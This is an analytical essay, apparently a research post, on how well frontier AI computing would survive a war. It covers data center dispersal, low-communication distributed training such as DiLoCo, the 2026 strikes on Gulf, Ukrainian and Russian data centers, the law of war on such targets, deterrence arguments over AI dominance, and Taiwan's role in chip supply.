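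Under a policy called "East Data, West Computing", China's government is moving computing into clusters in regions with plenty of land and energy. The Horinger area has 62 data center projects at various stages, and Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume* reports nearly 90 planned in the city of Ulanqab. Officials say that more than 80% of Horinger's computing serves Beijing, about 400 kilometers away, so many of its users depend on the network connection as well as the data centers.

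Sites also vary in how much they depend on a shared grid. The Chinese company Envision is building a campus in Ulanqab with its own wind farms and batteries, and aims to get over 60% of the electricity for the first two phases from the wind farms. American developers are installing gas turbines at their sites because grid connections take too long, as Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* explains. The turbines could also keep some sites running through a grid failure, if their gas supply held.

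### Chips that frontier developers don't use

Frontier developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the compute running at the end of 2025, and that the frontier laboratories at Google and Meta used about another 15%. These estimates are tentative, especially for Google and Meta, which divide their chips among many uses and don't publish the split. The remaining chips are used to select posts and advertisements for social media users, serve cloud customers, run openly published models and do other work.

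A developer that lost a data center could therefore take over chips now used for other work. Suppose the five leading developers had lost half of their combined 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Replacing those 3 million would have taken 30 to 50% of the 6 to 10 million that everyone else was running. Cloud customers and advertisers would have objected, but a government at war could have overruled them. Google could have reassigned some chips by itself, since it owns the ones that serve its other businesses.

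A large computing site has already passed from one frontier developer to a competitor by contract, without the chips moving. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI, which had built the site for itself.

Still, the other chips aren't a ready reserve. Strong demand raised rental prices by about 30% in early 2026. Some of the chips are old, and some need software that a particular developer doesn't have ready. Many are also at small sites, which would be a problem if a model has to be trained in one place. China may have more spare capacity, since the internet company Tencent put average use of the AI chips in Chinese computing centers below 30%. But idle chips there wouldn't help an American developer in a war with China.

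The supply of other chips may also shrink relative to what frontier developers need. For example, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and that their compute grows a third faster than the total each year. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and around 80% after five. If frontier developers then lost half their chips, there would be too few other chips to replace them.

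## Whether training has to happen in one place

If all the chips training a model had to be in the same building, the many small sites that survived an attack would be of little use for building frontier models, however many chips they held in total. Developers prefer very large sites partly because chips training the same model must keep exchanging results. But the heaviest traffic stays within a rack. Much less has to pass between distant sites, and developers can reduce it further by changing how they train.

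### What the chips exchange

Developers usually split the data in a big training run among groups of chips. Each group holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch of text. It then calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which each parameter should change. The groups average their gradients and make the same change to every copy. No group can start the next step until the slowest one has sent its gradient.

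Chips within a group exchange far more data than the groups exchange with each other. Many leading models are mixtures of experts, which contain many specialized sub-networks and use only a few for each token. The experts sit on different chips, so the chips must pass tokens to each other at every layer of the model. Nvidia builds racks in which each of 72 chips can exchange data with the others at 1.8 terabytes per second, while a chip's connection to other racks carries only 0.1 terabytes per second. Spreading one rack's chips over several cities would slow this kind of training enormously. Separating whole groups does less harm because they only have to average their gradients once per step.

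For a model of one trillion parameters at two bytes each, that exchange comes to about 2 terabytes. Over a link of one terabit per second, sending it takes

$$\frac{10^{12} \text{ parameters} \times 16 \text{ bits}}{10^{12} \text{ bits per second}} = 16 \text{ seconds}$$

Suppose the computing in each step takes 5 seconds and the chips then wait 16 seconds while the data travels. The chips would work for only 5 of every 21 seconds. If the sites exchanged updates once every 500 steps instead, the chips would work for about 42 minutes before each 16-second wait.

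| Link between sites | Time to send 2 terabytes | Time spent computing, exchange every step | Time spent computing, exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 0.3% | 61% |
| 1 terabit per second | 16 seconds | 24% | 99% |
| 100 terabits per second | 0.16 seconds | 97% | nearly 100% |

A developer with distant sites can therefore either buy much faster links or exchange updates less often.

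### Faster links

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines the first option through a hypothetical run that would use 10 gigawatts at 23 sites in the eastern United States. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, and the sites would exchange gradients at every step, as in ordinary training. Distance is a minor problem, since a signal covers the network's 4,800 kilometers of fiber in 24 milliseconds. Capacity is a bigger problem, because each link would have to carry 6,000 terabits per second, 30 times as much as a major transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch AI estimates the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. The gradient exchanges would add at most five days to a 100-day run.

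Companies already train across several sites, though mostly over shorter distances. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* collects their public statements. Google said it trained the first Gemini models across multiple sites, keeping all copies of the model synchronized, and OpenAI confirmed that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, Google later split the training of Gemini 2.5 among neighboring data center buildings. Nvidia tested multi-site training on a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

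Microsoft has announced the most ambitious network. Its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles apart, and GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* reports that a fiber network links them so they can operate as one system. Microsoft added 120,000 miles of fiber for its AI network in a year, according to TechInformed. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the manager Alistair Speirs describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a looser arrangement, in which the company assigns pre-training, reinforcement learning and other work to the chips that suit each task. Microsoft may therefore use the network as much to move separate jobs between sites as to spread one job across them.

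Long-distance links between data centers can still waste chip time. *Improving training time and GPU utilization in geo-distributed language model training* (Palak, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built at Microsoft Research India that sped up training across data centers but left some chips idle between exchanges. The researchers used that idle time for inference.

### Fewer exchanges

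The second option became much more practical with a method from Google DeepMind called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. One round goes as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy for a fixed number of steps, often dozens or hundreds, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with.
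4. The sites average these differences.
5. They apply the average to the shared starting model, which gives everyone a new common copy for the next round.

If $\theta$ is the shared model at the start of a round and $\theta_m$ is what site $m$ has at the end of its local steps, then for $M$ sites

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta - \theta_m\right), \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\,\Delta$$

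With $\alpha = 1$, this amounts to averaging the sites' models. DiLoCo also uses momentum, so each outer update carries over part of the direction of earlier ones, which produces a much better model than plain averaging. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) found that eight groups of chips trained this way did as well as groups that exchanged gradients at every step, with 500 times less communication.

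The original method sent the whole model at once at the end of each round. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) introduced a version that splits the model into pieces and sends them at different times while training continues. In the trillion-parameter example, spreading 2 terabytes over 500 steps would need an average of 6.4 gigabits per second, compared with 3,200 for sending the same amount during every step. Rounding each number to four bits would cut the average to 1.6 gigabits per second.

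Sites in both versions still had to wait for one another. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that removes this requirement. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, allows a short grace period for others, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. If a site fails, the program averages the updates without it. When the site returns, it copies the current model and resumes training.

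The Google team tested this by simulating 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, which meant a chip failed more than once a minute. With the chips split into eight independent groups, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could continue on fewer chips after a failure. The 5-billion-parameter models trained by the two methods scored almost the same on text, at 69.8 and 69.7. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a real run in which the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The run was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have been over those links.

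Random chip failures are a less severe test than war, in which a site might be lost permanently. But the tests also included the loss of whole groups of chips, and training continued. In principle, a developer that lost one of eight equal sites would lose an eighth of its training speed and any progress that site had made since its last update.

### What it costs in quality

The harm that low-communication training does to model quality is less settled. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) to estimate that splitting training across eight sites instead of one is equivalent to losing a third of the compute. If the penalty kept growing at that rate, 64 sites would need 2.25 times as much compute as one site to produce an equally good model, and 10,000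 would need about six times as much.

The Google team, by contrast, found that eight groups matched ordinary training at every size it tried, up to 9 billion parameters. The two results may be close, because a modest loss of compute might change benchmark scores by less than the noise. The team also reports that the method compares better with ordinary training as models get larger. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), by other researchers, still starts from the premise that reducing communication makes the combined update worse. For a frontier developer with a handful of big sites, a penalty of 0% to 50% more compute seems a reasonable guess.

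### The largest models so far

The largest model known to have been fully pre-trained this way is Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters. Volunteers trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Each participant ran 30 local steps, then sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, rounded to two bits each. It saved what it left out and added that to later updates. This compression shrank each update more than 146-fold, so participants spent 70 seconds exchanging data for every 20 minutes of computing.

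Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly higher than K2 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, two models of similar size trained in conventional data centers. It scored lower than both on some other tests. The comparison is rough because the models were trained on different data and LLaMA-2 dates from 2023.

Some projects have tried larger models without finishing them. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports on a 2026 test that divided a 100-billion-parameter model's layers among single chips in five American data centers. Training ran at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place, but the company stopped it after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of the number used to train Covenant-72B. In *Import AI 418*, Clark (2025) described a variant of DiLoCo that its developers had demonstrated on a 107-billion-parameter model. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 contributors, mostly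 with consumer graphics chips, trained a much smaller model, with 8.6 billion parameters, in 40 days.

All of this is a long way from the frontier. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, Covenant-72B took

$$6 \times (72 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.1 \times 10^{12}) \approx 5 \times 10^{23} \text{ operations}$$

which is about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. But this gap mostly reflects how few chips the volunteers had. No more than 20 participants contributed at a time, most of them probably with eight chips each. Epoch AI thinks that training over the internet at frontier scale is technically feasible, and that volunteer networks will fail to catch up this decade because they cannot gather enough hardware. A hyperscaler or a government at war would have the hardware, but it would be using the method at a thousand times the scale at which anyone has shown it to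 work.

### Work that spreads easily

Much of what developers do with their chips doesn't have to happen at one site. Inference is the clearest case. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* concludes that distance from users matters little for most purposes, because a model takes far longer to process a request than the data takes to travel around the world. Developers can also run small experiments at different sites, since each experiment fits on one site and doesn't depend on the others.

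Reinforcement learning falls in between. Updating the model still requires closely linked chips, but distant sites can separately generate the practice attempts, which take most of the computing. Each site needs a copy of the model and sends back only its attempts and their scores. The copy can be two to five updates out of date, so chips can keep working while a new version is being sent. In 2025, the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to improve a 32-billion-parameter model. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model.

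As reinforcement learning makes up a larger share of training, training becomes easier to spread across sites. But a new method that needed more communication between sites could reverse that, and Epoch AI gives this as one reason companies still like large campuses.

### The case against dispersal

A dispersed run depends on links that a single site doesn't need. If the sites exchange gradients at every step, one broken link can stop all of them. Low-communication methods give engineers more time to repair a link or route data around it, and let ordinary connections replace dedicated fiber. A long break would still be a problem, because the copies of the model drift further apart with every local step. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) warns that ignoring failed exchanges can make training unstable, and proposes exchanges between smaller groups that keep the differences between the copies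 small.

More sites also require more permits, more local staff and more complicated software. Guards, air defenses and spare equipment would cost extra at every location, even if the fiber is cheap compared with the chips. A government could defend one campus much more easily than 23. With 23 sites, however, losing one would remove only about 4% of the compute on average, instead of all of it.

Companies are dispersing training anyway because they can't get enough electricity in one place. Grid connections above 200 megawatts take more than 55 months to process. Epoch AI expects companies to link several sites once a training cluster exceeds about 10 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on equipment or networks to link separate facilities. Because the aim is to get enough power rather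 than to survive a war, the sites may still share a grid or a region.

### How much concentration the technology requires

Frontier training needs racks of closely linked chips, with enough at each site to hold a whole copy of the model and train it at a useful speed. A data center with thousands of suitable chips could do that, and even a very large model would not need a campus the size of Colossus 2. Beyond that scale, developers seem to concentrate chips mostly because it is cheaper and more convenient. A developer that lost its biggest site could spread the next run over several smaller ones if it had the software ready and could connect them, though the run would need some extra computing.

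The surviving chips would also have to work together. The Google team trained one model on two generations of TPUs running at different speeds, without making the faster chips wait for the slower ones. The model matched the quality of one trained with the faster chips waiting. That is encouraging for pooling old hardware with new, but both generations were Google's own. A pool of TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia chips from competing companies would need more engineering.

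## Whether a war would reach the data centers

The argument for a halt assumes that a major war would destroy or cut off the places that hold compute. Nearly all the direct evidence about data centers dates from 2026. *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih*, in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, calls Iran's strikes in March the first deliberate attack on a large data center in a war. By autumn, Russia and Ukraine were bombing each other's data centers. Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* quotes Doug Madory, an internet analyst at the security company Infoblox, who thinks 2026 will be the first year in which drone strikes on data centers are common.

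### Iranian strikes in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was also damaged. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) attributes that damage to debris from a downed drone, while Delo considers it unclear whether Iran aimed at the site. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. Some bank payments and ride-hailing apps in the region stopped working. In April, drones struck Amazon's facilities in Bahrain again and disrupted service there, according to *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026).

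Amazon asked customers to move their work to other regions and spent months trying to recover the rest. On September 15, six and a half months after the first strikes, it announced that it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" that customers had kept only at two of the sites. According to the notice, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. The outage was therefore much shorter for customers who had copies.

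Amazon divides each region into availability zones, each with one or more data centers, so that a customer using two zones can keep working if one fails. The strikes damaged several zones at once, which Amazon said was more than its services could withstand. This arrangement protects well against unrelated accidents. If each of two zones has a 1% chance of being down on a given day, both will be down on only one day in 10,000. But an enemy who can hit one zone can probably hit its neighbor on the same night, so the chance of losing both is much closer to the chance of losing one. An AI developer that keeps every copy of its best model in neighboring buildings would take the same risk.

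About a month after the first strikes, Iran named American companies it considered military targets in the Gulf. Clancy and Naugle note that Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia were on the list alongside weapons makers such as Boeing. Iran then threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a $30 billion data center project for OpenAI. It did not carry out that threat, but the UAE has since reportedly put the project under review. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed.

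### Russian strikes on Ukraine

Russian forces attacked several Ukrainian data centers in September 2026. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) lists sites belonging to De Novo, New-Telco, United DC, Vodafone and Omega Telecom, and a UkrSibbank site attacked in early October. By late November, the Russian defense ministry had also reported a strike on MKM Telecom's server rooms, according to Kommersant's *«Герани» поразили дата-центр и объекты энергетики на Украине*. The most recent strike hit a data center in Dnipro on December 2, and nobody has published the extent of the damage.

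Most of this comes from the Russian ministry, which says the sites served Ukraine's army or intelligence services. CNews and Kommersant repeat these claims without independent evidence. Neither reports how long each site was down, although CNews says some Ukrainian internet and hosting providers had trouble after the strikes in late September.

The hosting company MiroHost says a Russian attack destroyed its Kyiv data center on September 23, while the staff were in a shelter elsewhere. It says only about one customer in 20 was affected, because it had reserved enough computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia to take over. Much of Ukraine's digital infrastructure also runs on Amazon's cloud, so operators can move services to another country when a local site fails, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services*.

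### Ukrainian strikes on Yandex and Sberbank

Yandex runs Russia's main search engine, a large cloud business and many everyday apps. Between October 8 and 11, Ukrainian drones hit three of its six data centers. *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) reports that the first attack completely halted the site in Sasovo, the next disabled part of the site in Kaluga, and the last took the site in Vladimir offline. Taxi and food orders failed as far away as Kyrgyzstan. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) also reports problems with an airport's online services and glucose monitoring for people with diabetes.

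On October 11, the day of the third strike, Yandex said its services were gradually returning but some functions were still unavailable, according to Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026). The key functions of every service were working again by October 29, three weeks after the first strike, according to a Yandex statement to investors reported in Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). In November, the company said it had recovered all but 2.84% of the affected cloud customers' data, which was permanently lost. Customers who had turned on Yandex's backup tools lost nothing, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*.

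The damaged buildings will take longer to restore. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) cites an industry source who expects replacement equipment to take up to six months to arrive. Russia has to import most of it under sanctions and while world demand is high.

The sites in Sasovo and Vladimir also held Yandex's three supercomputers, which it uses partly to train AI models. They run on Nvidia A100 chips, an older type that Russia would struggle to replace. In mid-October, the Council on Foreign Relations article predicted that the strikes would set Russian AI back. Ten days later, Yandex announced that all three machines were undamaged and had been moved to new locations. CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026) reports that Yandex said they would resume training language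 models but gave no date. Yandex had good reason to reassure its customers, and no outsider has confirmed that the machines are intact.

On October 14, drones hit a data center in Balakovo, on the Volga, owned by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. The regional governor said the strike killed one person and damaged homes, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes a Sberbank data center in Russia* (2026). A Sberbank executive confirmed the attack but said all the bank's systems were working normally. This may be because the site was still under construction. It is due to house Russia's biggest supercomputer from 2027, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's biggest data centre*, and nobody has said whether the strike will delay that. TechRadar counts about five Russian data centers struck in October, including at least one owned by the internet company VK.

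### How much AI computing was at stake

None of these sites is known to have trained a frontier model. Yandex and Sberbank are the main Russian AI developers, and Cyprus Mail puts them up to nine months behind the American and Chinese leaders. A Kremlin-aligned university that the Council on Foreign Relations article cites puts Russia as much as three to five years behind. The hardware was also tiny by frontier standards. TechRadar's figures give the three supercomputers a combined peak of 70.1 petaflops in the high-precision arithmetic that scientists use, in which one A100 reaches 0.0195 petaflops. In the 8-bit arithmetic used for H100-equivalents, an A100 is 0.315 times as fast as an H100, so

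$$\frac{70.1}{0.0195} \approx 3{,}600 \text{ chips}, \qquad 3{,}600 \times 0.315 \approx 1{,}100 \text{ H100-equivalents}$$

That is less than a thousandth of what Colossus 2 has. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* lists the Kaluga site at 63 megawatts. That is about a twentieth of Colossus 2's power.

The strikes are better evidence about what happens to data centers in general. An attack can stop a data center without destroying its chips. If Yandex's account is true, its supercomputers stopped because their buildings stopped operating. MiroHost's building, by contrast, was a total loss. A forecast of wartime damage therefore needs to estimate how much computing would stop at each site and how much would be permanently lost.

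Chips that survive still need a site with power and cooling. Yandex had to find room for about 3,600 surviving chips and could not say when they would restart. Moving hundreds of thousands of chips from a damaged American campus would require hundreds of megawatts of spare power and cooling, which hardly any existing site has. The owner might do better to repair the building than to move the chips.

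Saved data is much easier to protect. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes, so a developer can easily keep copies in several cities. Each extra copy gives spies another chance to steal the model, which is a reason to keep few of them, but keeping at least two in different cities would prevent a single drone strike from destroying the only copy.

Customers of Amazon and MiroHost recovered quickly partly because the attackers hit only a few sites and plenty of computers elsewhere were available. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found that the automated accounts thought to have run on Yandex's servers had moved to other hosts. Work on frontier AI is harder to move. According to a Mint article on the strikes, small local facilities can take over some processing but cannot replace the large clusters that train advanced AI. If several of the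 biggest campuses stopped at once, their users would have to displace other work from the remaining big sites.

### The American and Chinese interiors

Every data center hit in 2026 was within drone range of a neighboring enemy. Iran is across the Gulf from the UAE and Bahrain, and Russia and Ukraine share a long border. The continental United States has no hostile neighbor, and the Pacific separates it from China. Ukraine's attack on Balakovo shows that a large country with strong air defenses can't assume its interior is safe, but not that anyone could sustain such attacks across an ocean.

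The United States and China each have missiles or bombers that could reach the other's territory. These weapons are expensive and limited in number, and in a war over Taiwan, commanders would want them for air bases, ships, ports and headquarters. American forces could reach China's interior more easily than Chinese forces could reach America's, because the United States has bases and allies in Asia. But China's AI computing doesn't seem to be much more concentrated by site than America's. The larger of the two Inner Mongolia campuses described earlier has about 4% of China's roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, while Colossus 2 has about 5% of America's 27 million.

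Suppose an enemy's bombing could put five American data centers out of action each month, about as many sites as Ukraine put out of action in Russia in October. In this scenario, the enemy starts with the largest, every site it hits stays down, and half of the chips inside survive. Each site after the first five has 130,000 H100-equivalents, the average for the rest of the sites on Epoch AI's list.

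| Sites hit | Time needed | American compute out of action | American compute destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5 largest | 1 month | 18% | 9% |
| Those and 50 more | 11 months | 41% | 21% |
| Those and 120 more | 25 months | 75% | 37% |

The attacker gains most in the first month, because later strikes hit smaller sites. These figures are shares of today's stock, so they leave out new chips. If chips kept arriving at the peacetime rate and sites were ready to hold them, the total would more than double in 11 months, and the country would have more working compute than before the war despite losing 55 sites. If deliveries had stopped, it would have about three-fifths of its prewar compute. Bombing at this pace could therefore do lasting damage mainly if the country also lost its supply of new chips. The assumed pace is also generous to the attacker, because Ukraine had much less distance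 to cover.

An attacker could avoid the problem of distance by using saboteurs already inside the country. But each act of sabotage needs people and preparation, and after the first few, guards and police across the country would be on alert. Sabotage seems more likely to delay a few developers by weeks or months than to disable most of a country's compute.

Cyberattacks could reach many sites on the same day, so they are the most likely way to stop a large share of compute without a nuclear war. But they usually leave the chips working, so developers could clean their systems and restart from saved copies. Secret tampering might delay them longer. A developer that suspected an enemy had altered its training data or experimental results would have to work out which results it could still trust, and might repeat months of research. The strikes of 2026 provide no evidence of how well frontier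 developers would cope with cyberattacks.

A conventional war with China would probably leave most American compute intact, although the largest campuses might not all survive. War would be much more likely to destroy data centers if they were in the Gulf or near China, or if the war turned nuclear.

### When a data center is a lawful target

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty from 1977, lets armies attack only military objectives. Under Article 52, a building qualifies if it meets two conditions at the same time:

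1. Its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action.
2. Destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment.

If an army doubts whether a normally civilian building serves the enemy's forces, it must presume that the building does not. Russia, Ukraine and China are parties to the treaty. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, though many states regard this definition as binding on everyone by custom.

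Kubo Mačák, an expert on the law of war, told Politico that a Yandex data center might meet the test if it stored military intelligence or ran AI tools for the army, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*. Hosting propaganda accounts would not be enough, he said. Joseph Jarnacki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, thought the strikes probably broke the law.

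Politico reports that Ukraine meant to disrupt military planning and communications. The sites it struck would meet the first condition if they were really used for those purposes. Kyiv also called the strikes a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers, but that wouldn't make them lawful, because Article 52 prohibits reprisals against civilian objects. The Ukrainian sites would also meet the first condition if Russia's claims about them were true, but outsiders cannot check those claims.

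Most large data centers serve civilians and may serve an army too. Military use can make a building a lawful target even if nearly all its customers are civilians. The attacker must then weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage and call off the attack if the harm would be excessive. Deaths and wrecked homes clearly count as harm, but the law is less settled on how much weight to give to a week without payments or to lost data, which were the main effects of the Yandex strikes on civilians.

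Whether a frontier AI data center could lawfully be attacked would depend on what its chips were doing. A site running models that help an army choose targets or read satellite images contributes to military action today. A site training a model for release next year is harder to classify. "Purpose" in Article 52 covers intended future use, so a planned military model could meet the first condition. But the second condition requires a definite advantage, and the benefit of delaying an unfinished model is speculative. If a government took over the leading developers for a wartime project, that could keep frontier AI development going, but it would also remove much of this doubt and make the data centers more clearly lawful to bomb.

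The United States reads the first condition more broadly than most of its allies. Its reading covers objects that sustain an enemy's ability to fight, such as major export industries, and a country fighting the United States could use the same reading to argue that a profitable AI industry qualifies. The law seems to have done little to restrain attackers in 2026.

### Whether rivals would sabotage a bid for AI dominance

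Iran, Russia and Ukraine attacked data centers for reasons that had little to do with the race to build better AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the race would also give states a reason to attack them. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state with a decisive lead in AI could disarm or dominate its rivals, and that a state that lost control of its AI could endanger everyone. Rivals would have reason to act before either happened. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks, and bomb data centers if nothing milder worked. If every state expected this, none would try to race to dominance. The three call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction,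 and believe it already exists. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear what would provoke an attack, and to build data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Clancy and Naugle also expect AI powers to attack each other's resources. They diagram what a country needs for AI, including chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, and treat each as something the country can build up and its rival can degrade. The diagrams show how an arms race could lead to sabotage, but they don't include numbers yet, so we can't use them to estimate how likely sabotage is.

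Whether a state would attack comes down to a comparison. Let $q$ be the chance that an attack really delays the rival's project, $V$ the value of the delay, and $E$ the expected cost of retaliation. Attacking makes sense only if

$$q \cdot V > E$$

and critics have questioned all three terms.

Detection affects both $q$ and $V$. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that states cannot reliably tell how close a rival is to a decisive lead. Satellites show where the big campuses are and roughly how much power they can use, but not what the chips are computing. An important new training method might leave no visible sign. A state could therefore miss a real bid for dominance, or attack a project that was only serving customers. Spies inside the companies could supply some of the missing information, and a state can act without being certain. But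 the less it knows, the harder it is to agree with its rival on what counts as a provocation.

Even a well-timed attack might not work for long. The leading project would still have its saved models and its researchers, and it could move to other sites, since low-communication training lets distant data centers share a run. The attacker would gain some months and then face an angry rival with better defenses. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could reply that months matter a lot if AI is improving very fast, and that the attacker could strike again.

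Escalation raises $E$. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of the research organization RAND doubt the comparison between preventive sabotage and nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a state that does nothing stays safe, and each side threatens only to retaliate. Preventive sabotage requires a state to strike first, in peacetime, at a country that may have nuclear weapons. Covert cyberattacks carry less risk of escalation but are also less likely to stop a project for long.

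The importance of $V$ depends on how far AI could overcome nuclear weapons, which *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) examines. If a country with far better AI still couldn't prevent a nuclear counterattack, it might win more proxy wars, but it could not safely invade a nuclear power and would not rule the world. A rival that understood this would have much less reason to risk war by bombing data centers. Goldstein and Salib suspect that arsenals may be quite hard for AI to disable, because the weapons use old technology, are not on networks and are partly hidden on submarines.

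They are unsure of this, and they consider the alternative very dangerous. A state that thought AI was about to neutralize its arsenal might give more people the authority to launch or build a system that fires automatically, either of which would increase the risk of an accidental launch. A government might still prefer these measures to attacking a superpower's data centers, since it could take them on its own territory without firing at anyone. Sabotage would then be only one of several possible responses, and a state might not try it first.

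The discussion so far concerns an attack that might start a war. If the United States and China were already fighting over something else, each would have less to lose by hitting the other's data centers, but would still have to worry that the other might mistake missiles flying toward its homeland for a nuclear attack. Ukraine struck data centers inside Russia, a nuclear power, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence about China and the United States, because Russia and Ukraine had already been at war for more than four years and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons.

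Attacking a rival's data centers in a third country, as Iran did with Amazon's in the Gulf, carries less of this risk. About 18% of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China, and American companies own some of it. If the two governments were at war but trying to keep the fighting off their own territory, those sites would probably be the most exposed.

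## What a war over Taiwan would do to the supply of AI chips

Losing data centers matters much less while new chips keep arriving. Nearly all new AI chips pass through Taiwan, so a war there could stop the supply without any strike on the United States. How long it stopped would depend on whether China blockaded the island, destroyed its chip factories or captured them, and on what factories elsewhere could make in the meantime.

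### Taiwan's share

People quote different percentages for Taiwan's share of the chip industry, mostly because they are counting different things. For leading-edge chips, which only the newest manufacturing processes can produce, the usual estimate is about 90%. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said 97% in January 2026, a slight overstatement according to Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, a New York Times investigation.

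Another common figure is 92%. Vision of Humanity, a website about peace and conflict research, gives it as Taiwan's past share of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips (processors rather than memory). Fortune (2023) used the same number for TSMC's share of production. TSMC's share and Taiwan's were nearly the same then, but they differ more now that TSMC also produces in Arizona. Mint's *‘No more wafers’* (December 2026) says TSMC makes more than 90% of leading-edge chips. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) puts over 90% of the company's total capacity in Taiwan. If both figures were exactly 90%, Taiwan's own share would be 81%, so 90% may now be slightly high for the island.

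Lower figures for Taiwan's share of chip production cover wider markets. By Vision of Humanity's count, which includes memory and the simple chips in cars and appliances, Taiwan made about 20% of the world's chips. Figures between 60% and 70% usually refer to contract manufacturing, in which one company makes chips that another has designed.

Nearly all AI chips still depend on Taiwan. Since July 2026, TSMC has made some of Nvidia's GB300 processors in Arizona, but it flies them to Taiwan for packaging (Saleem 2026, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*). Mint reports that TSMC was still doing all its advanced packaging in Asia in December. Nvidia also depends on Taiwan after the chips are packaged. Its newest system, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 suppliers there, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the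 Stakes for Taiwan*.

TSMC plans to build 13 more plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad, according to Wallstreetcn's account of the company's October 2026 earnings call.

### Blockade, destruction and capture

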